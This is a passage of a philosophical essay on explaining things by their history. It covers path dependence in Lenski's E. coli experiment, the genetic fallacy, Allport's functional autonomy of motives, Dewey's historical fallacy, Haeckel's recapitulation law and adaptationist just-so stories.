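Several philosophers have replied that such explanations are causal. Skow (2017), in *Levels of Reasons and Causal Explanation*, distinguishes the reasons why something happened from the reasons why those count as reasons. If someone strikes a match and it lights, the striking is a reason why it lit, and the oxygen in the room is a reason why striking it had that effect. Skow thinks the cause of today's sex ratio is just that the population was never all male or all female, and that Fisher's reasoning about grandchildren explains why this was enough to produce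 the ratio. Pendergraft, in *In Defense of a Causal Requirement on Explanation*, accepts that Fisher's account doesn't describe the actual causal processes, but argues that it still gives causal information. Rice (2013), in *Moving Beyond Causes*, sides with Sober, arguing that many explanations of this kind are too idealised to represent the real causes accurately.

Skow's reply is plausible, since someone can accept that selection is a causal process without knowing the course it took. But whoever is right about the word "causal", both sides agree that nobody needs to know the actual route. Some history is still necessary, because the population must have had enough generations to reach the balance and can't have started with only one sex. How much more is needed depends on the case. A marble in a bowl ends up at the bottom wherever someone drops it, but a marble in an egg box could settle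 in any of the hollows, so explaining where it settled requires saying roughly where it started. Sober called these global and local equilibria.

Other outcomes are path dependent, meaning that they depend on the order or accidents of earlier events as well as on the starting conditions and the pressures at work. In the best-known experimental case, the biologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from the same strain in 1988. Apart from some interruptions, researchers have moved a hundredth of each population into fresh liquid every day since then. The liquid contains a little glucose, which the bacteria eat, and a lot of citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't take in when oxygen is present. After about 31,500 generations, bacteria that could live on citrate appeared in one of the populations.

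The ability to use citrate might have come from a single, very rare mutation that could have happened in any of the populations at any time, or it might have depended on earlier mutations in the population that evolved it. Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski tested these possibilities in "Historical Contingency and the Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population of *Escherichia coli*" (2008). Lenski's laboratory had frozen samples every 500 generations, so they could thaw bacteria from different dates and let them evolve again. They found no citrate users among 8.4 trillion cells of the original strain, or among 9 trillion cells descended from samples taken in the first 15,000 generations. Later samples were significantly more likely to produce citrate users. They concluded that at least one mutation that made the ability more likely to evolve had arisen by generation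 20,000.

Dustin Van Hofwegen, Carolyn Hovde and Scott Minnich challenged the importance of this history in 2016. They grew *E. coli* in conditions that strongly favoured any cell able to use citrate, and obtained 46 independent citrate-using mutants, some within a few dozen generations. So *E. coli* doesn't need 20,000 generations of preparation to evolve this ability. But their result doesn't undermine the replays, which compared early and late samples under the same conditions. The outcome was path dependent in Lenski's flasks, even though a different environment can make it easy to reach.

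Path dependence is compatible with the present state screening off the past. A thawed cell's past can affect its descendants only through what is in the cell now. If a laboratory could build an identical cell from scratch, we should expect it to have the same chance of producing citrate users. The replays show that knowing the original strain and the daily routine, which all twelve populations shared, is a poor substitute for knowing the state of each population.

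### Triggering and structuring causes

Even when a present state screens off the past, we can still ask why the system is in a state that makes it respond as it does. To address this question, Dretske (2004), in *Psychological vs. Biological Explanations of Behavior*, distinguished triggering causes from structuring causes. A triggering cause comes before an effect and regularly brings it about. A structuring cause makes the triggering cause have that effect. Moving a computer mouse triggers the movement of the cursor, and the hardware and programming are the structuring causes. For the heater, a drop below 19 degrees is the triggering cause, and the electrician supplied a structuring cause by connecting the relay to the heater rather than to the doorbell.

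Learning supplies structuring causes too. Suppose a dog runs to the front door when it hears its lead rattle. The rattle triggers the run, but it does so because walks followed the rattling in the past and this changed the dog's brain. A physiologist who knew the brain well enough could trace the process from the ear to the legs without mentioning walks. The physiologist could also point to the connections in the dog's brain to explain why the rattle makes it run to the door instead of hiding under the table. But to explain why the dog has those connections, the physiologist would have to mention the walks.

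*Can mental representations be triggering causes?* (2003) reports that many critics complained that Dretske had explained why a type of mental state causes one type of movement rather than another, but not how what a state is about helps to cause each particular movement. The complaint is partly fair. If we know the dog's connections and hear the rattle at six o'clock this evening, the earlier walks don't help us predict this evening's run. Dretske's distinction shows why the past can still explain something, even though it doesn't make the past a direct cause of the run.

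Screening off compares P(B | S, H) with P(B | S), and the state S is given in both. The remaining question, about the dog's connections, concerns P(S | H), the probability that the dog would end up in this state given its history. Knowing how S produces B doesn't answer that question, but the answer doesn't always require a detailed history. If almost any routine of rattles and walks would have trained the dog, the explanation can leave out the details of the walks, whereas an explanation of Lenski's citrate users has to mention the earlier mutations in that one population.

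## Inferring truth, worth or present function from origin

A dog runs to the door when its lead rattles because of past walks, but knowing this doesn't tell anyone whether it will get a walk tonight. People often draw conclusions that a thing's history alone doesn't support: that a belief is false because of how someone came to hold it, that a thing still has the function it first had, or that it is nothing more than what it grew out of. Each of these inferences needs a different extra premise to work.

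### From origin to truth or worth

Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel introduced the term "genetic fallacy" in their textbook *An Introduction to Logic and Scientific Method* (1934). Srinivasan notes in *Genealogy, Epistemology and Worldmaking* that they used it for two mistakes. One is assuming that whatever is logically simplest must have come first in time. The other is supposing that the history of a science, an art or an institution can replace a logical analysis of its structure. Frege mocked a similar mistake in writers on number. Later textbooks widened the term. According to Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, it now usually refers to judging a belief or theory by its origin, though logicians disagree about whether it covers praising a belief for its origin as well as condemning it.

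In the simplest case, someone concludes that a belief is false because it came from a bad source. Some German physicists under the Nazis rejected relativity as "Jewish physics", but Einstein's ancestry has no bearing on whether starlight bends as it passes the sun. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach, whom the Nazis had forced out of his post in Berlin, wrote a book in Istanbul that separated how someone arrives at a theory (the "context of discovery") from what supports it (the "context of justification"). Srinivasan reports that he seems to have drawn the distinction partly to answer attacks like these. She adds that, if the distinction is right, his reasons for drawing it don't matter to philosophy.

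William James had attacked the same way of arguing in *The Varieties of Religious Experience* (1902). His opponents, whom he called medical materialists, dismissed Saint Paul's vision on the road to Damascus as an epileptic seizure and Saint Teresa as a hysteric. James answered that every state of mind depends on the state of the body, including an atheist's disbelief, so if a bodily cause discredited one belief, it would discredit them all. His own rule was "By their fruits ye shall know them, not by their roots". He said defenders of religion made the same mistake in reverse when they vouched for a doctrine because it came from revelation or had a pope's authority.

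James's point about the body is a good one, and it shows that a critic has to supply a cause that would have produced the belief even if the belief were false. His rule is less reliable. It works better for worth than for truth, since a mother's false belief that her missing son is alive may keep her going for years. James did count a belief's fit with everything else we know among its fruits, which helps, but ignoring roots altogether throws away evidence. *The Value of Genetic Fallacies* (Ward, 2010) repeats an everyday case in which a clunking noise makes a driver believe that the car needs servicing. The noise is both the cause of the belief and a good reason for it.

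Klement argues that a belief's origin can support it. If someone believes that the cat is on the mat because she can see it there in good light from a few feet away, her belief is probably true, because people who form beliefs in that way are nearly always right. It is harder to show from its origin that a belief is false. The critic would need a process that usually produces false beliefs, or one in which the fact that makes the belief false also causes it. Klement's example is an arrangement of mirrors that makes a cat under the mat look as if it were on top. Such cases are rare, and even wishful thinking, though unreliable, sometimes produces true beliefs by luck.

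A little probability theory shows what a critic achieves by exposing an unreliable source. Let B be the fact that someone believes or asserts a claim p. Then

P(p | B) / P(not-p | B) = [P(B | p) / P(B | not-p)] × [P(p) / P(not-p)]

The last bracket gives the odds that p is true before anyone speaks. The bracket before it measures how much more likely the person is to assert p if it is true than if it is false. Suppose a mountain bridge is closed on one day in a hundred, and a villager tells drivers so on 90% of the days when it is closed and, by mistake, on 1% of the days when it is open. The starting odds that the bridge is closed are 1 to 99. The villager's report multiplies them by 90, so a driver who hears it should think there is about a 48% chance that the bridge is closed.

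Now suppose the driver learns that the villager owns a café on the detour and tells everyone, every day, that the bridge is closed. His word then multiplies the odds by 1, so the probability falls back to 1%, where it would have been if he had said nothing. Learning his motive has changed the driver's estimate a great deal, even though the motive is not evidence that the bridge is open. Klement says that a belief from a haphazard source is as likely to be true as false, but this holds only for claims that had even odds to begin with. A dubious origin can therefore greatly weaken the case for an improbable claim if people's belief in it was the main evidence for it.

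We rarely know exactly how a belief arose, so we often have to ask what best explains it. Klement imagines being sure that the 2004 Olympics will be in Athens without remembering where he learned it. He doesn't pick up such convictions at random, so the best explanation is that he read it in a newspaper or learned it in a similar way, and he can conclude that it is probably true. A philosopher might similarly argue that people agree widely about some moral questions because they have some access to moral truths.

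When a philosopher argues from people's agreement in their moral beliefs, a critic can reply that upbringing or evolution explains the agreement better. Klement argues that this reply is legitimate, although it looks like a textbook genetic fallacy, because the philosopher's argument depends on how people came by those beliefs. Even if the critic refutes the argument, they haven't shown that the beliefs are false.

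As Ward describes it, Freud's *The Future of an Illusion* traces the belief that good is rewarded and evil punished after death to people's need, beginning in childhood, to make their helplessness bearable. Freud concluded that the belief is unjustified but not that it must be false, and remarked that a poor girl who dreams of marrying a prince may turn out to be right. If his history is correct, the fact that so many people have believed in an afterlife is weak evidence for one. But his history doesn't weaken independent arguments for an afterlife, and its accuracy is in doubt.

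Srinivasan doubts that critics can get even this far with moral or religious beliefs. She imagines a critic who says that her feminism is the product of left-wing indoctrination, since a different education would have given her different views. She would answer that she formed her views by reflecting on women's experiences with the help of feminist theory, not by accepting whatever she was taught. The critic would object that she has to assume feminism is true to count this as a better method, but the critic has to assume feminism is unjustified to treat her method as no better than indoctrination. The critic's own view of what makes a belief justified also came from some particular education.

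The bridge case is easier because a driver can check the villager's record by going to look at the bridge. No one can check a moral upbringing that way, so the critic may have no neutral means of showing that the upbringing would have produced the belief whether or not it was true.

Genealogies, or critical histories of ideas and values, can do more than refute a view. According to Srinivasan, they also show what people commit themselves to by holding it. Someone who thinks her moral beliefs are knowledge must also think that her upbringing was fortunate in a way that other people's was not. Srinivasan calls this genealogical luck. People are comfortable saying they were luckier than William Paley, who took the intricacy of living things as proof of a designer and died before Darwin was born, because Paley would probably have changed his mind if he had seen Darwin's evidence. It is less comfortable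 to say this about living opponents who are equally intelligent and sincere and have heard the same arguments.

A genealogy can also show an idea's effects, such as whose power it supports and what it discourages people from thinking about. Srinivasan's examples include the historian Samuel Moyn's argument that the language of human rights, which became prominent in the 1970s, has helped to legitimise Western intervention in other countries. Moyn also argues that it has left room for inequality to grow, because human rights require only that everyone has enough. The philosopher John Tasioulas objects that Moyn blames human rights for the failures of the people who apply them. Srinivasan replies that Moyn's claim is about the effects of talking in this way. Someone could accept his whole history and still believe that everyone has these rights. Since people have changed how they describe the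 world before, they can do so again, as campaigners did when they got others to recognise that a husband can rape his wife.

Epstein (2010), in *History and the Critique of Social Concepts*, raises a dilemma for critics who use history to judge a practice. Suppose officials introduced a prison rehabilitation scheme for publicity. If the scheme does prisoners no harm today, its origin is irrelevant. If it does harm them, a critic can find that out by examining the current scheme and doesn't need the history.

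This is the argument from screening off, applied to worth instead of prediction, and it has the same limit, because it assumes that the critic can see the present state well enough. Epstein himself imagines election districts whose defenders say the boundaries protect a black minority. The records might show that the people who drew the boundaries meant to pack black voters into one district, where they would make up 90% of the vote, and leave them short of a majority in several others. Those records would give a critic reason to check the neighbouring districts, but the critic would need the figures for those districts to know whether the boundaries do harm today. Some questions of worth are also partly about the past. Whether a government is legitimate, for example, may depend on how it was chosen.

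### From first use to present use

A historian who knows what a thing was first used for may assume that it still serves that purpose. In the second essay of *On the Genealogy of Morality* (1887), Nietzsche criticised the reverse assumption, made by people who found a present purpose in punishment, such as deterrence, and took it to be the reason punishment began. He held that the cause of a thing's origin is entirely separate from its eventual usefulness, because whoever gains control of a thing puts it to new uses. He thought that the procedures of punishment were older than their use for punishing, and he listed about a dozen purposes they had served since, including preventing further harm, compensating the victim, frightening onlookers and celebrating the defeat of an enemy.

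Nietzsche attributed these changes to a will to power at work in everything that happens, but his point about punishment requires only that a practice can outlast the reason for it. Srinivasan nevertheless reads him as using history to reveal what morality does now. She argues that a genealogy traces both how a practice began and what kept it going at each later stage, which may include the present.

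Stephen Jay Gould and Elisabeth Vrba named this kind of change in "Exaptation—A Missing Term in the Science of Form" (1982). They reserved "adaptation" for a feature that natural selection built for its current role. An exaptation is a feature that helps an organism survive or reproduce today but wasn't built by selection for that role. Selection may have built it for something else, or it may have arisen as a by-product of other changes.

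Their best-known example was feathers. On the account they favoured, feathers first kept small dinosaurs or early birds warm, then helped them catch insects, and only later served for flight. Feathers were therefore an exaptation for flight, since selection had already produced them for other uses. Selection then reshaped the feathers and forelimbs for flying, so the wing also includes adaptations in the ordinary sense.

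Since the 1990s, palaeontologists have found many dinosaurs that had feathers or simple filaments and could not fly, which is strong evidence that feathers came before flight. Feathers may first have been used for display or camouflage rather than warmth, since *Sinosauropteryx*, one of the first of these dinosaurs to be found, seems to have had a striped tail. Biologists can work out how a swift's feathers keep it in the air by studying swifts, without knowing what feathers were first used for.

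An inference from first use to present use succeeds if the thing has lasted because it kept serving that use, and no other use has since replaced it. Hearts have pumped blood for hundreds of millions of years, and an animal whose heart stops pumping dies, so a biologist can safely guess that the heart of a newly discovered fish pumps blood too. For feathers, the guess would fail for a swift but succeed for a penguin chick, whose down keeps it warm. Some philosophers define a part's function by the past effects that explain why the part is there, but even their definition doesn't require that function to be the earliest use.

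Allport (1937) made a similar argument about people in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*. He accepted that every adult purpose can be traced to infancy, but claimed that the connection breaks as a person matures and that any remaining bond is "historical, not functional". He was arguing against Freud, and against the psychologist William McDougall, who held that a few inborn instincts supply the energy for everything adults want.

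Allport gives the example of a man who went to sea to earn a living and came to love it. He is now a wealthy banker and no longer needs the wages, but he longs for the sea as much as ever, or more. Allport also mentions a student who takes a course because it meets at a convenient hour and becomes absorbed in the subject for life.

Allport supports this with a principle close to Lewin's, that motives always act in the present. But Freud could accept that principle, because he thought the childhood wish persists unconsciously in the adult and still acts. To refute him, Allport needs evidence that the old motive has gone, which is much harder to show than that the new one is at work.

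The experiments on rats come closest. Willard Olson painted rats' ears with collodion, a liquid that dries to a film, and the rats scratched and cleaned themselves to remove it. He repeated the treatment four days later. From then on, these rats made significantly more cleaning movements than untreated ones. A month after the experiment began, a microscope showed no irritation of the ears, but the rats were still making the movements very often. Allport admits that the experiment doesn't show whether the habit was permanent.

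The microscopic examination makes it unlikely that skin damage kept the rats scratching, but the nerves in their ears may have become more sensitive without any visible change, in which case the rats still itched. Something about the cage may also have triggered the scratching, because the rats had learned to scratch there. Researchers could have tested the first possibility by numbing the ears and the second by moving the rats to a different cage. Even if the scratching had continued in both tests, it would show only that a rat's scratching can continue after its original cause is gone, and a banker's love of the sea is a very different kind of motive.

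Allport's other evidence has similar gaps:

- Rats that learn a task when hungry will often perform it when they are full. Hunger can't be driving them, but they may still like the taste of the food.
- Workers who speed up for a bonus may keep up the pace after the bonus ends. They may also be afraid of what the manager would say if they slowed down.
- A mollusc that burrows in time with the tide will keep to that rhythm for several days in a laboratory, where there is no tide. This excludes the outside cause, but the animal may have been born with the rhythm, in which case no new motive has developed.
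- A writer named William Ellery Leonard traced his phobia to a childhood fright from a locomotive, and the phobia persisted. Allport took such cases to show that a neurosis can become independent of its roots. But finding a cause doesn't remove it, just as learning that a nail caused a puncture doesn't mend the tyre. Leonard may also have found the wrong cause.

Allport's example of the ex-sailor has the same problem. The man doesn't need the money, but the sea may have given him other things from the start, such as company or distance from his family. If he longs for the sea because he misses the company of a crew, a season with a rowing club should ease the longing and a week of sailing alone should not. Allport's example includes no such test.

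In 1940 the philosopher Peter Bertocci published a critique of Allport's theory, asking why every old habit doesn't become a motive of its own and what keeps a person's traits constant. Allport replied that a motive may be independent of its origins but never of the ego, because all motives serve the person who has them. He added that it is more reasonable to take a motive at face value unless someone proves that an instinct or an infantile fixation sustains it.

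That last reply places the burden of proof on one side without offering any evidence. A Freudian would say that taking things at face value is exactly how one misses a hidden motive. If neither side can test its claim in a particular case, the sensible response is to leave that case undecided.

Allport had already answered a version of Bertocci's first question, raised by McDougall. McDougall pointed out that adults have perfected walking and dressing, yet few of them do either for its own sake. Allport conceded that a perfected skill seldom supplies its own motive, and argued that only unfinished ones do. A child learning to walk will practise for the pleasure of it, and a musician never stops improving. This is plausible for music, but it doesn't fit the scratching rats, who had nothing left to learn about cleaning their ears. It also suggests that a general urge to finish or master things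 may lie behind all these interests, and that urge would be one of the shared, lifelong motives Allport wanted to do without.

Allport's evidence rules out particular causes, such as wages, hunger or a sore ear, in particular cases. It gives us reason to expect that some adult motives persist after whatever first produced them is gone, but it can't rule out a hidden motive that has lasted since childhood. By 1961 he had listed exceptions, including drives, some neuroses and infantile fixations, and he admitted that a psychologist can't always tell whether a given motive is one of them. His advice to study motives in their present structure still holds, because the surest way to find a hidden motive is to look for what it does now.

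### From "derived from X" to "nothing but X"

McDougall traced a knick-knack collector's enthusiasm, an old philanthropist's kindness and a mother's care for her children to the same parental instinct. This shared origin does not show that collecting is really just parenting. We cannot infer that A is nothing but X because A developed from X, since every adult developed from a single cell but is not just a single cell. Dewey had rejected the same inference for conscience and animal instinct, as we have seen.

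Waddington (1960), a developmental biologist, thought philosophers worried too much about this mistake. In *The Ethical Animal*, he complained that they used the phrase "genetic fallacy" to dismiss any interest in how meanings arise. He agreed that deriving A from X doesn't show that A is nothing but X, but he thought this so elementary that few biologists needed a philosopher to remind them. He said that in the dispute over Darwin, Bishop Wilberforce, not the biologist T. H. Huxley, was tempted to think that descent from monkeys would make people no more than monkeys.

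Waddington uses the sea squirt to show what an origin can reveal. The adult is a bag-shaped animal that lives fixed to a rock and filters food from the water, and zoologists once classed it with the molluscs. Its larva looks like a tadpole and has a stiff rod along its back, as the embryos of fish and humans do. The larva shows that sea squirts are related to vertebrates, which would be very hard to guess from the adult, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the adult is nothing but a tadpole.

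But he was too generous to his colleagues, because some biologists do make the inference about human motives. In 1974 the biologist Michael Ghiselin argued that natural selection leaves no room for genuine charity, and wrote, "Scratch an 'altruist', and watch a 'hypocrite' bleed." Selection may well have favoured kindness because it helped kind people leave descendants, but it doesn't follow that a woman who gives blood is secretly thinking about her descendants. Her motive is a separate fact from the reason her ancestors came to have such motives.

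The inference becomes valid with the extra premise that nothing relevant was added or rearranged between X and A. Editors of ancient texts sometimes have good grounds for such a premise. If they can show that a scribe copied one surviving manuscript from another and had no other source, they set the copy aside, because it contains no evidence about the lost original that the older manuscript lacks. But if the scribe also consulted a second manuscript that has since disappeared, the copy may preserve a correct reading found nowhere else. So even when editors know which manuscript the scribe copied from, they have to compare the two texts to see whether the copy contains anything new.

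McDougall and Freud also relied on a premise of this kind. They thought motives were channels for energy from the instincts, and that learning could redirect this energy but never create a new source of it. If so, the collector's enthusiasm really is parental energy in a new channel. Allport rejected the premise, so his dispute with them is about fact rather than logic. Anyone who says that a language model is only a next-word predictor because training adjusted it to predict words relies on a similar premise about what training can add.

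Whether a thing is "nothing but" something else also depends on the question being asked. Snow is nothing but water if the question is what it is made of, but whether it will bear a skier's weight depends on how the molecules are arranged.

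## Reading the end into the beginning, and inventing the history

Sometimes the history itself is wrong. For example, someone might say that a path across a park formed because people kept to it when they crossed the grass. People keep to the path now because it is there, but the first walkers had no path to follow, so keeping to it can't be how the path formed.

### Dewey's historical fallacy

In *The Reflex Arc Concept in Psychology* (1896), Dewey called this mistake the "psychological or historical fallacy". Someone commits it by describing a process in terms that are true only because the process has finished. If the outcome had already existed, Dewey wrote, "there would have been no necessity for the process". The fallacy is different from believing that a result could have come about in only one way, though short summaries sometimes describe it like that. Someone who knows that a path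 could have formed in several ways can still misdescribe how it did form.

Dewey was criticising the reflex arc, an idea psychologists had borrowed from physiology. According to this idea, a sensation comes in, the brain processes it and a movement goes out. The standard example, which Dewey took from William James's textbook, was a child who sees a candle's light and reaches for it, then feels the burn and pulls back. On the usual reading, the light and the burn are stimuli, and the reach and the withdrawal are the responses to them.

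Dewey objected that the sequence doesn't begin with a sensation of light. The child is already looking, and head and eye movements affect what the child sees. Looking also guides the reach, so if the child's eyes wander, the hand will too. The burn then changes what the child sees, since a candle now looks like something that hurts to touch. Dewey therefore preferred the word "circuit" to "arc".

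The fallacy arises because the terms "stimulus" and "response" fit habits that have already formed. When a hen feels eggs beneath her, she sits. When an adult's foot meets the floor, the other foot swings forward. Each act leads to the next in an order that already serves a purpose, such as hatching chicks or crossing the room, so an observer can reasonably call one act the stimulus and the next the response.

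Dewey then imagined a child who has reached for bright lights before. Sometimes this was fun, sometimes it led to something good to eat, and sometimes it ended in a burn. Faced with another bright light, the child hesitates. A psychologist who says that the light is the stimulus for reaching has assumed the connection that the child is still working out. Until the child can tell what sort of light this is, it isn't yet a stimulus to reach or to hold back. Dewey thought that people notice a sensation as separate from what they are doing only when a smooth activity breaks down, as it does here.

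Psychologists would make the same mistake about addition if they said that a six-year-old who counts to work out 4 + 3 is slowly retrieving the answer from memory. On the memory account, counting is how the answer gets into memory, and a child who already had it there wouldn't need to count.

### James's psychologist's fallacy

James had already described a related mistake in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). He called it the psychologist's fallacy and defined it as a psychologist's "confusion of his own standpoint with that of the mental fact" under study. A psychologist studying someone's thought about an object usually knows the object too, and may suppose that the other person knows it in the same way. For example, a psychologist who knows that lemonade contains lemon juice and sugar may report that a drinker has separate sour and sweet sensations, when the drinker notices a single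 taste. James also warned against assuming that a mental state is aware of itself as the psychologist is aware of it. A man furious with his neighbour may be thinking only about the neighbour, even though anyone watching can see his fury.

James's fallacy is to confuse two points of view, which can happen without any change over time, as in the lemonade example. Dewey's is to confuse two stages of a process, and the path example shows that the process need not involve a mind. An adult describing a child can easily commit both at once. Suppose a toddler points at a horse and says "dog". An adult will probably say she has mistaken the horse for a dog. But if the toddler uses "dog" for any four-legged animal, she has made no mistake about the horse, and the adult has credited her with the adult meaning of the word, which she will learn only later.

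### Living relatives and Haeckel's law

James accepted that comparisons with animals and children could help show where features of the adult mind came from. But he called interpreting their minds "necessarily wild work", because investigators have so much freedom to find what they expect. He gave the example of an observer who decides that a child has no self-consciousness because the child talks about himself in the third person.

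Even an observer who reads an animal's mind correctly may still treat the animal as an ancestor, as if living species stood on a ladder with adult humans at the top. Humans and chimpanzees both descend from an ape that lived roughly six or seven million years ago, and the chimpanzee's line has been evolving ever since, just as ours has. Chimpanzees walk on their knuckles, but it doesn't follow that this ancestor did. Gorillas do too, which might suggest that all three species descend from a knuckle-walker, but differences between chimpanzee and gorilla wrist bones have led some anatomists to think that the two apes evolved the habit separately.

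Treating a child as a model of an ancestral adult is the same kind of mistake, and in the late nineteenth century a supposed law of nature supported it. The German zoologist Ernst Haeckel, in *The Evolution of Man*, stated the law as "Ontogeny is a recapitulation of phylogeny", meaning that the development of an individual repeats the evolution of its species. He thought an embryo passes in quick succession through the adult forms of its ancestors. For example, he took the folds in a human embryo's neck to represent the gills of an ancestral fish. He applied the law to minds as well as bodies. The American psychologist G. Stanley Hall adopted it in *Adolescence* (1904), arguing that children at play rehearse what their remote ancestors did.

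Some of the evidence against this law predates it. In 1828 the embryologist Karl Ernst von Baer reported that features shared by a large group of animals appear in an embryo before those that distinguish one species from another. On his account, a human embryo looks like a fish embryo but never like an adult fish. The folds in the embryo's neck fit his account better than Haeckel's. They become gills in fish, but in humans they develop into parts of the jaw, ear and throat without ever having been gills.

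Embryologists also found stages out of evolutionary order. Teeth evolved before tongues, but a mammal embryo forms its tongue first. In some animals, development even runs opposite to Haeckel's law. The axolotl, a Mexican salamander, breeds while it still has the feathery gills that its ancestors had only as larvae, so the adult resembles its ancestors' young.

*A Standard System to Study Vertebrate Embryos* notes that Haeckel modified and simplified his drawings of several embryos, for which critics have often attacked him. It also notes that he had a name, "caenogeneses", for the departures from the ancestral sequence that he knew were common in development. Allowing for such departures was reasonable, since evolution can change embryos as well as adults. But if a defender of Haeckel's law can treat every stage that fits the law as inherited and every stage that doesn't as a later disturbance,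 no embryo could count against it.

Von Baer's rule has exceptions too. *The vertebrate phylotypic stage and an early bilaterian-related stage in mouse embryogenesis* points out that the earliest stages can differ greatly between species. A mouse's fertilised egg divides completely, for instance, while in a zebrafish only a cap of cells on top of the yolk divides. *Galloanseran cranial development highlights exceptions to von Baer's laws* adds exceptions from bird skulls. Many biologists now prefer an hourglass model, in which related embryos start out different, become more alike in the middle of development and then diverge again.

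Damatac, Ullrich and colleagues (2026) tested this model in *A cellular basis for the hourglass pattern in vertebrate embryogenesis* by comparing gene activity in the cells of mouse and zebrafish embryos. The two species were most alike when the tube that becomes the brain and spinal cord began to form, about seven and a half days into a mouse's development and ten hours into a zebrafish's. The same was true of each cell lineage they matched between the species, including neurons and skin. This is good evidence for a resemblance in gene activity, though it comes from only two species.

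It is less certain that embryos also look most alike in the middle of development. *A Standard System to Study Vertebrate Embryos* denies that they have any highly conserved stage with a common set of visible features. *The revolutionary developmental biology of Wilhelm His, Sr* criticises comparisons based on overall likeness because they can't distinguish between features that two species inherited from a common ancestor and features that arose independently.

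Despite these disputes, embryos can be evidence of ancestry, as the sea squirt's larva is. But the hourglass model gives no reason to think that an embryo passes through the adult forms of its ancestors. There is even less reason to think that a four-year-old, who has a modern human brain that is still growing, reasons like an adult of some earlier species.

### Conjectural history and the spandrels of San Marco

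Embryologists can watch embryos grow, but nobody recorded most of evolution or the beginnings of most human institutions. People are tempted to fill the gap with what probably happened. In the 1790s the Scottish philosopher Dugald Stewart called this "conjectural history" and praised Adam Smith's use of it. Smith's account of money is a well-known example. A baker with only bread to offer can't get meat from a butcher who already has enough bread, so sensible people keep a stock of something that nearly everyone will accept.

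This shows that money could have arisen without anyone planning it, which is a useful reply to someone who thinks only a ruler could have invented it. In Craver's terms, it is a how-possibly account, though of a history instead of a mechanism. It isn't evidence that money did arise this way. The anthropologist Caroline Humphrey wrote in 1985 that nobody had ever described a pure barter economy, let alone seen money emerge from one.

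In *The spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian paradigm* (1979), Gould and the geneticist Richard Lewontin accused biologists of accepting stories about natural selection on similar grounds. The title refers to the basilica of San Marco in Venice, where the central dome rests on rounded arches. Where two arches meet at a corner, they leave a tapering triangular space, which Gould and Lewontin called a spandrel. Each of the four spaces holds a mosaic of an evangelist above a man pouring water, who represents a biblical river. The mosaics fit so well that a visitor might think the builders made the spaces to hold them. Gould and Lewontin argued that the spaces were a by-product of putting a dome on arches, and that the artists used them afterwards. A by-product that an organism later puts to use is one kind of exaptation.

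Gould and Lewontin complained that biologists divide an organism into separate traits, imagine a benefit for each one and, if the evidence rules that benefit out, imagine another. *Tyrannosaurus* probably used its tiny front legs for something, but selection may not have made them small for that use. They may have shrunk as a by-product of changes that enlarged the head and hind legs. Critics call such accounts just-so stories, after Rudyard Kipling's tales of how animals got their features. Saphra has made the same complaint about some explanations of trained networks.

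The philosopher Daniel Dennett replied in 1995 that the builders of San Marco could have supported the dome in other ways, and may have chosen this one partly because it gave them good surfaces for mosaics. If he is right, Gould and Lewontin's example was itself a plausible story that needed checking, which would weaken their example but support their warning.

In *How to Carry Out the Adaptationist Program?*, Mayr (1983) defended looking first for an explanation by selection. He argued that biologists can test a claim about selection but can hardly prove that a trait arose by chance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Adaptationism* calls this a methodological position and distinguishes it from the much stronger claim that selection alone is enough to explain most traits. A biologist can take Mayr's advice and still conclude that selection had little to do with a particular trait.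 But the advice works only if biologists test their claims about selection and are willing to give them up, since otherwise they can't discover that selection was the wrong explanation.

Black-headed gulls carry broken eggshells away from the nest soon after their chicks hatch. Tinbergen suspected that the white inside of the shell attracts predators, and he and his colleagues tested this by laying out gull eggs with broken shells at various distances. Predators took more of the eggs that had a shell close by. The experiment shows that removing shells protects eggs now, but the habit might have begun for some other reason.

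A comparison with another gull strengthens the case. Kittiwakes nest on narrow cliff ledges that few predators can reach, and they leave the shells in the nest. One comparison is weak evidence, and adding more species doesn't always help. Ten closely related gulls that all remove shells may have inherited the habit from one ancestor, in which case they count as one example instead of ten. Biologists therefore use family trees to estimate how many times a trait evolved independently.

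Optimality models allow a more exact test, because they predict how much of something an animal should do if selection has had its way. Some tiny wasps lay their eggs in the pupae of flies, and the young wasps mate with one another where they hatch. If only one female has laid eggs there, her sons can mate only with their sisters. A few sons are enough, and any more would be wasted. If several females have laid eggs there, a mother's sons can also mate with other females' daughters, so sons become more valuable. In 1967 the biologist W. D. Hamilton calculated that when *n* females lay eggs in the same place, the best proportion of sons is

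(n − 1) / 2n

This gives 25% sons for two females and 45% for ten. As *n* grows, the proportion approaches the 50% in Fisher's argument. For a single female it is zero, which in practice means just enough sons to fertilise her daughters. This is the simplest version of the model and ignores some complications of wasp genetics.

The wasps do produce a larger proportion of sons when more females share a host. The biologist Steven Orzack and Sober consider such rough agreement too weak to show that a trait is optimal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they also want the numbers to match and different individuals to fit the model equally well, because selection strong enough to bring the trait to its optimum should have brought every female there. They then compare the model with one that includes other influences, such as chance or limits on development. When Orzack and his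 colleagues studied one of these wasp species, they found inherited differences in how females from the same population adjusted their proportion of sons. So Hamilton was probably right that selection favours this adjustment, but selection hasn't made every female do it optimally.

Gould and Lewontin were therefore right that plausibility isn't evidence, and their opponents were right that biologists can do better than plausibility, though many still don't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy criticizes claims of optimality that still appear without even one rival hypothesis. Zhang argues that it is virtually impossible to test the general claim that selection matters more than anything else in evolution, partly because nobody knows what would count as a fair sample of traits. But a biologist can find out why gulls remove eggshells without settling that general claim.

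### Darwin's moth

A hypothesis about the past is more convincing if it predicts something surprising that turns out to be true. In 1862 Darwin examined *Angraecum sesquipedale*, an orchid from Madagascar with nectar at the bottom of a hollow spur nearly 30 centimetres long. He thought that selection had lengthened the spur because insects pick up pollen as they strain to reach the nectar. If so, some insect had to be able to reach it, and Darwin predicted that Madagascar had a moth with an extraordinarily long tongue.

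The moth was unknown to science for another four decades, according to *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a paper that urges AI researchers to make predictions of this kind. The prediction was risky because no one had seen such a moth on the island, and the orchid might have turned out to pollinate itself or to rely on a small insect that crawled down the spur.

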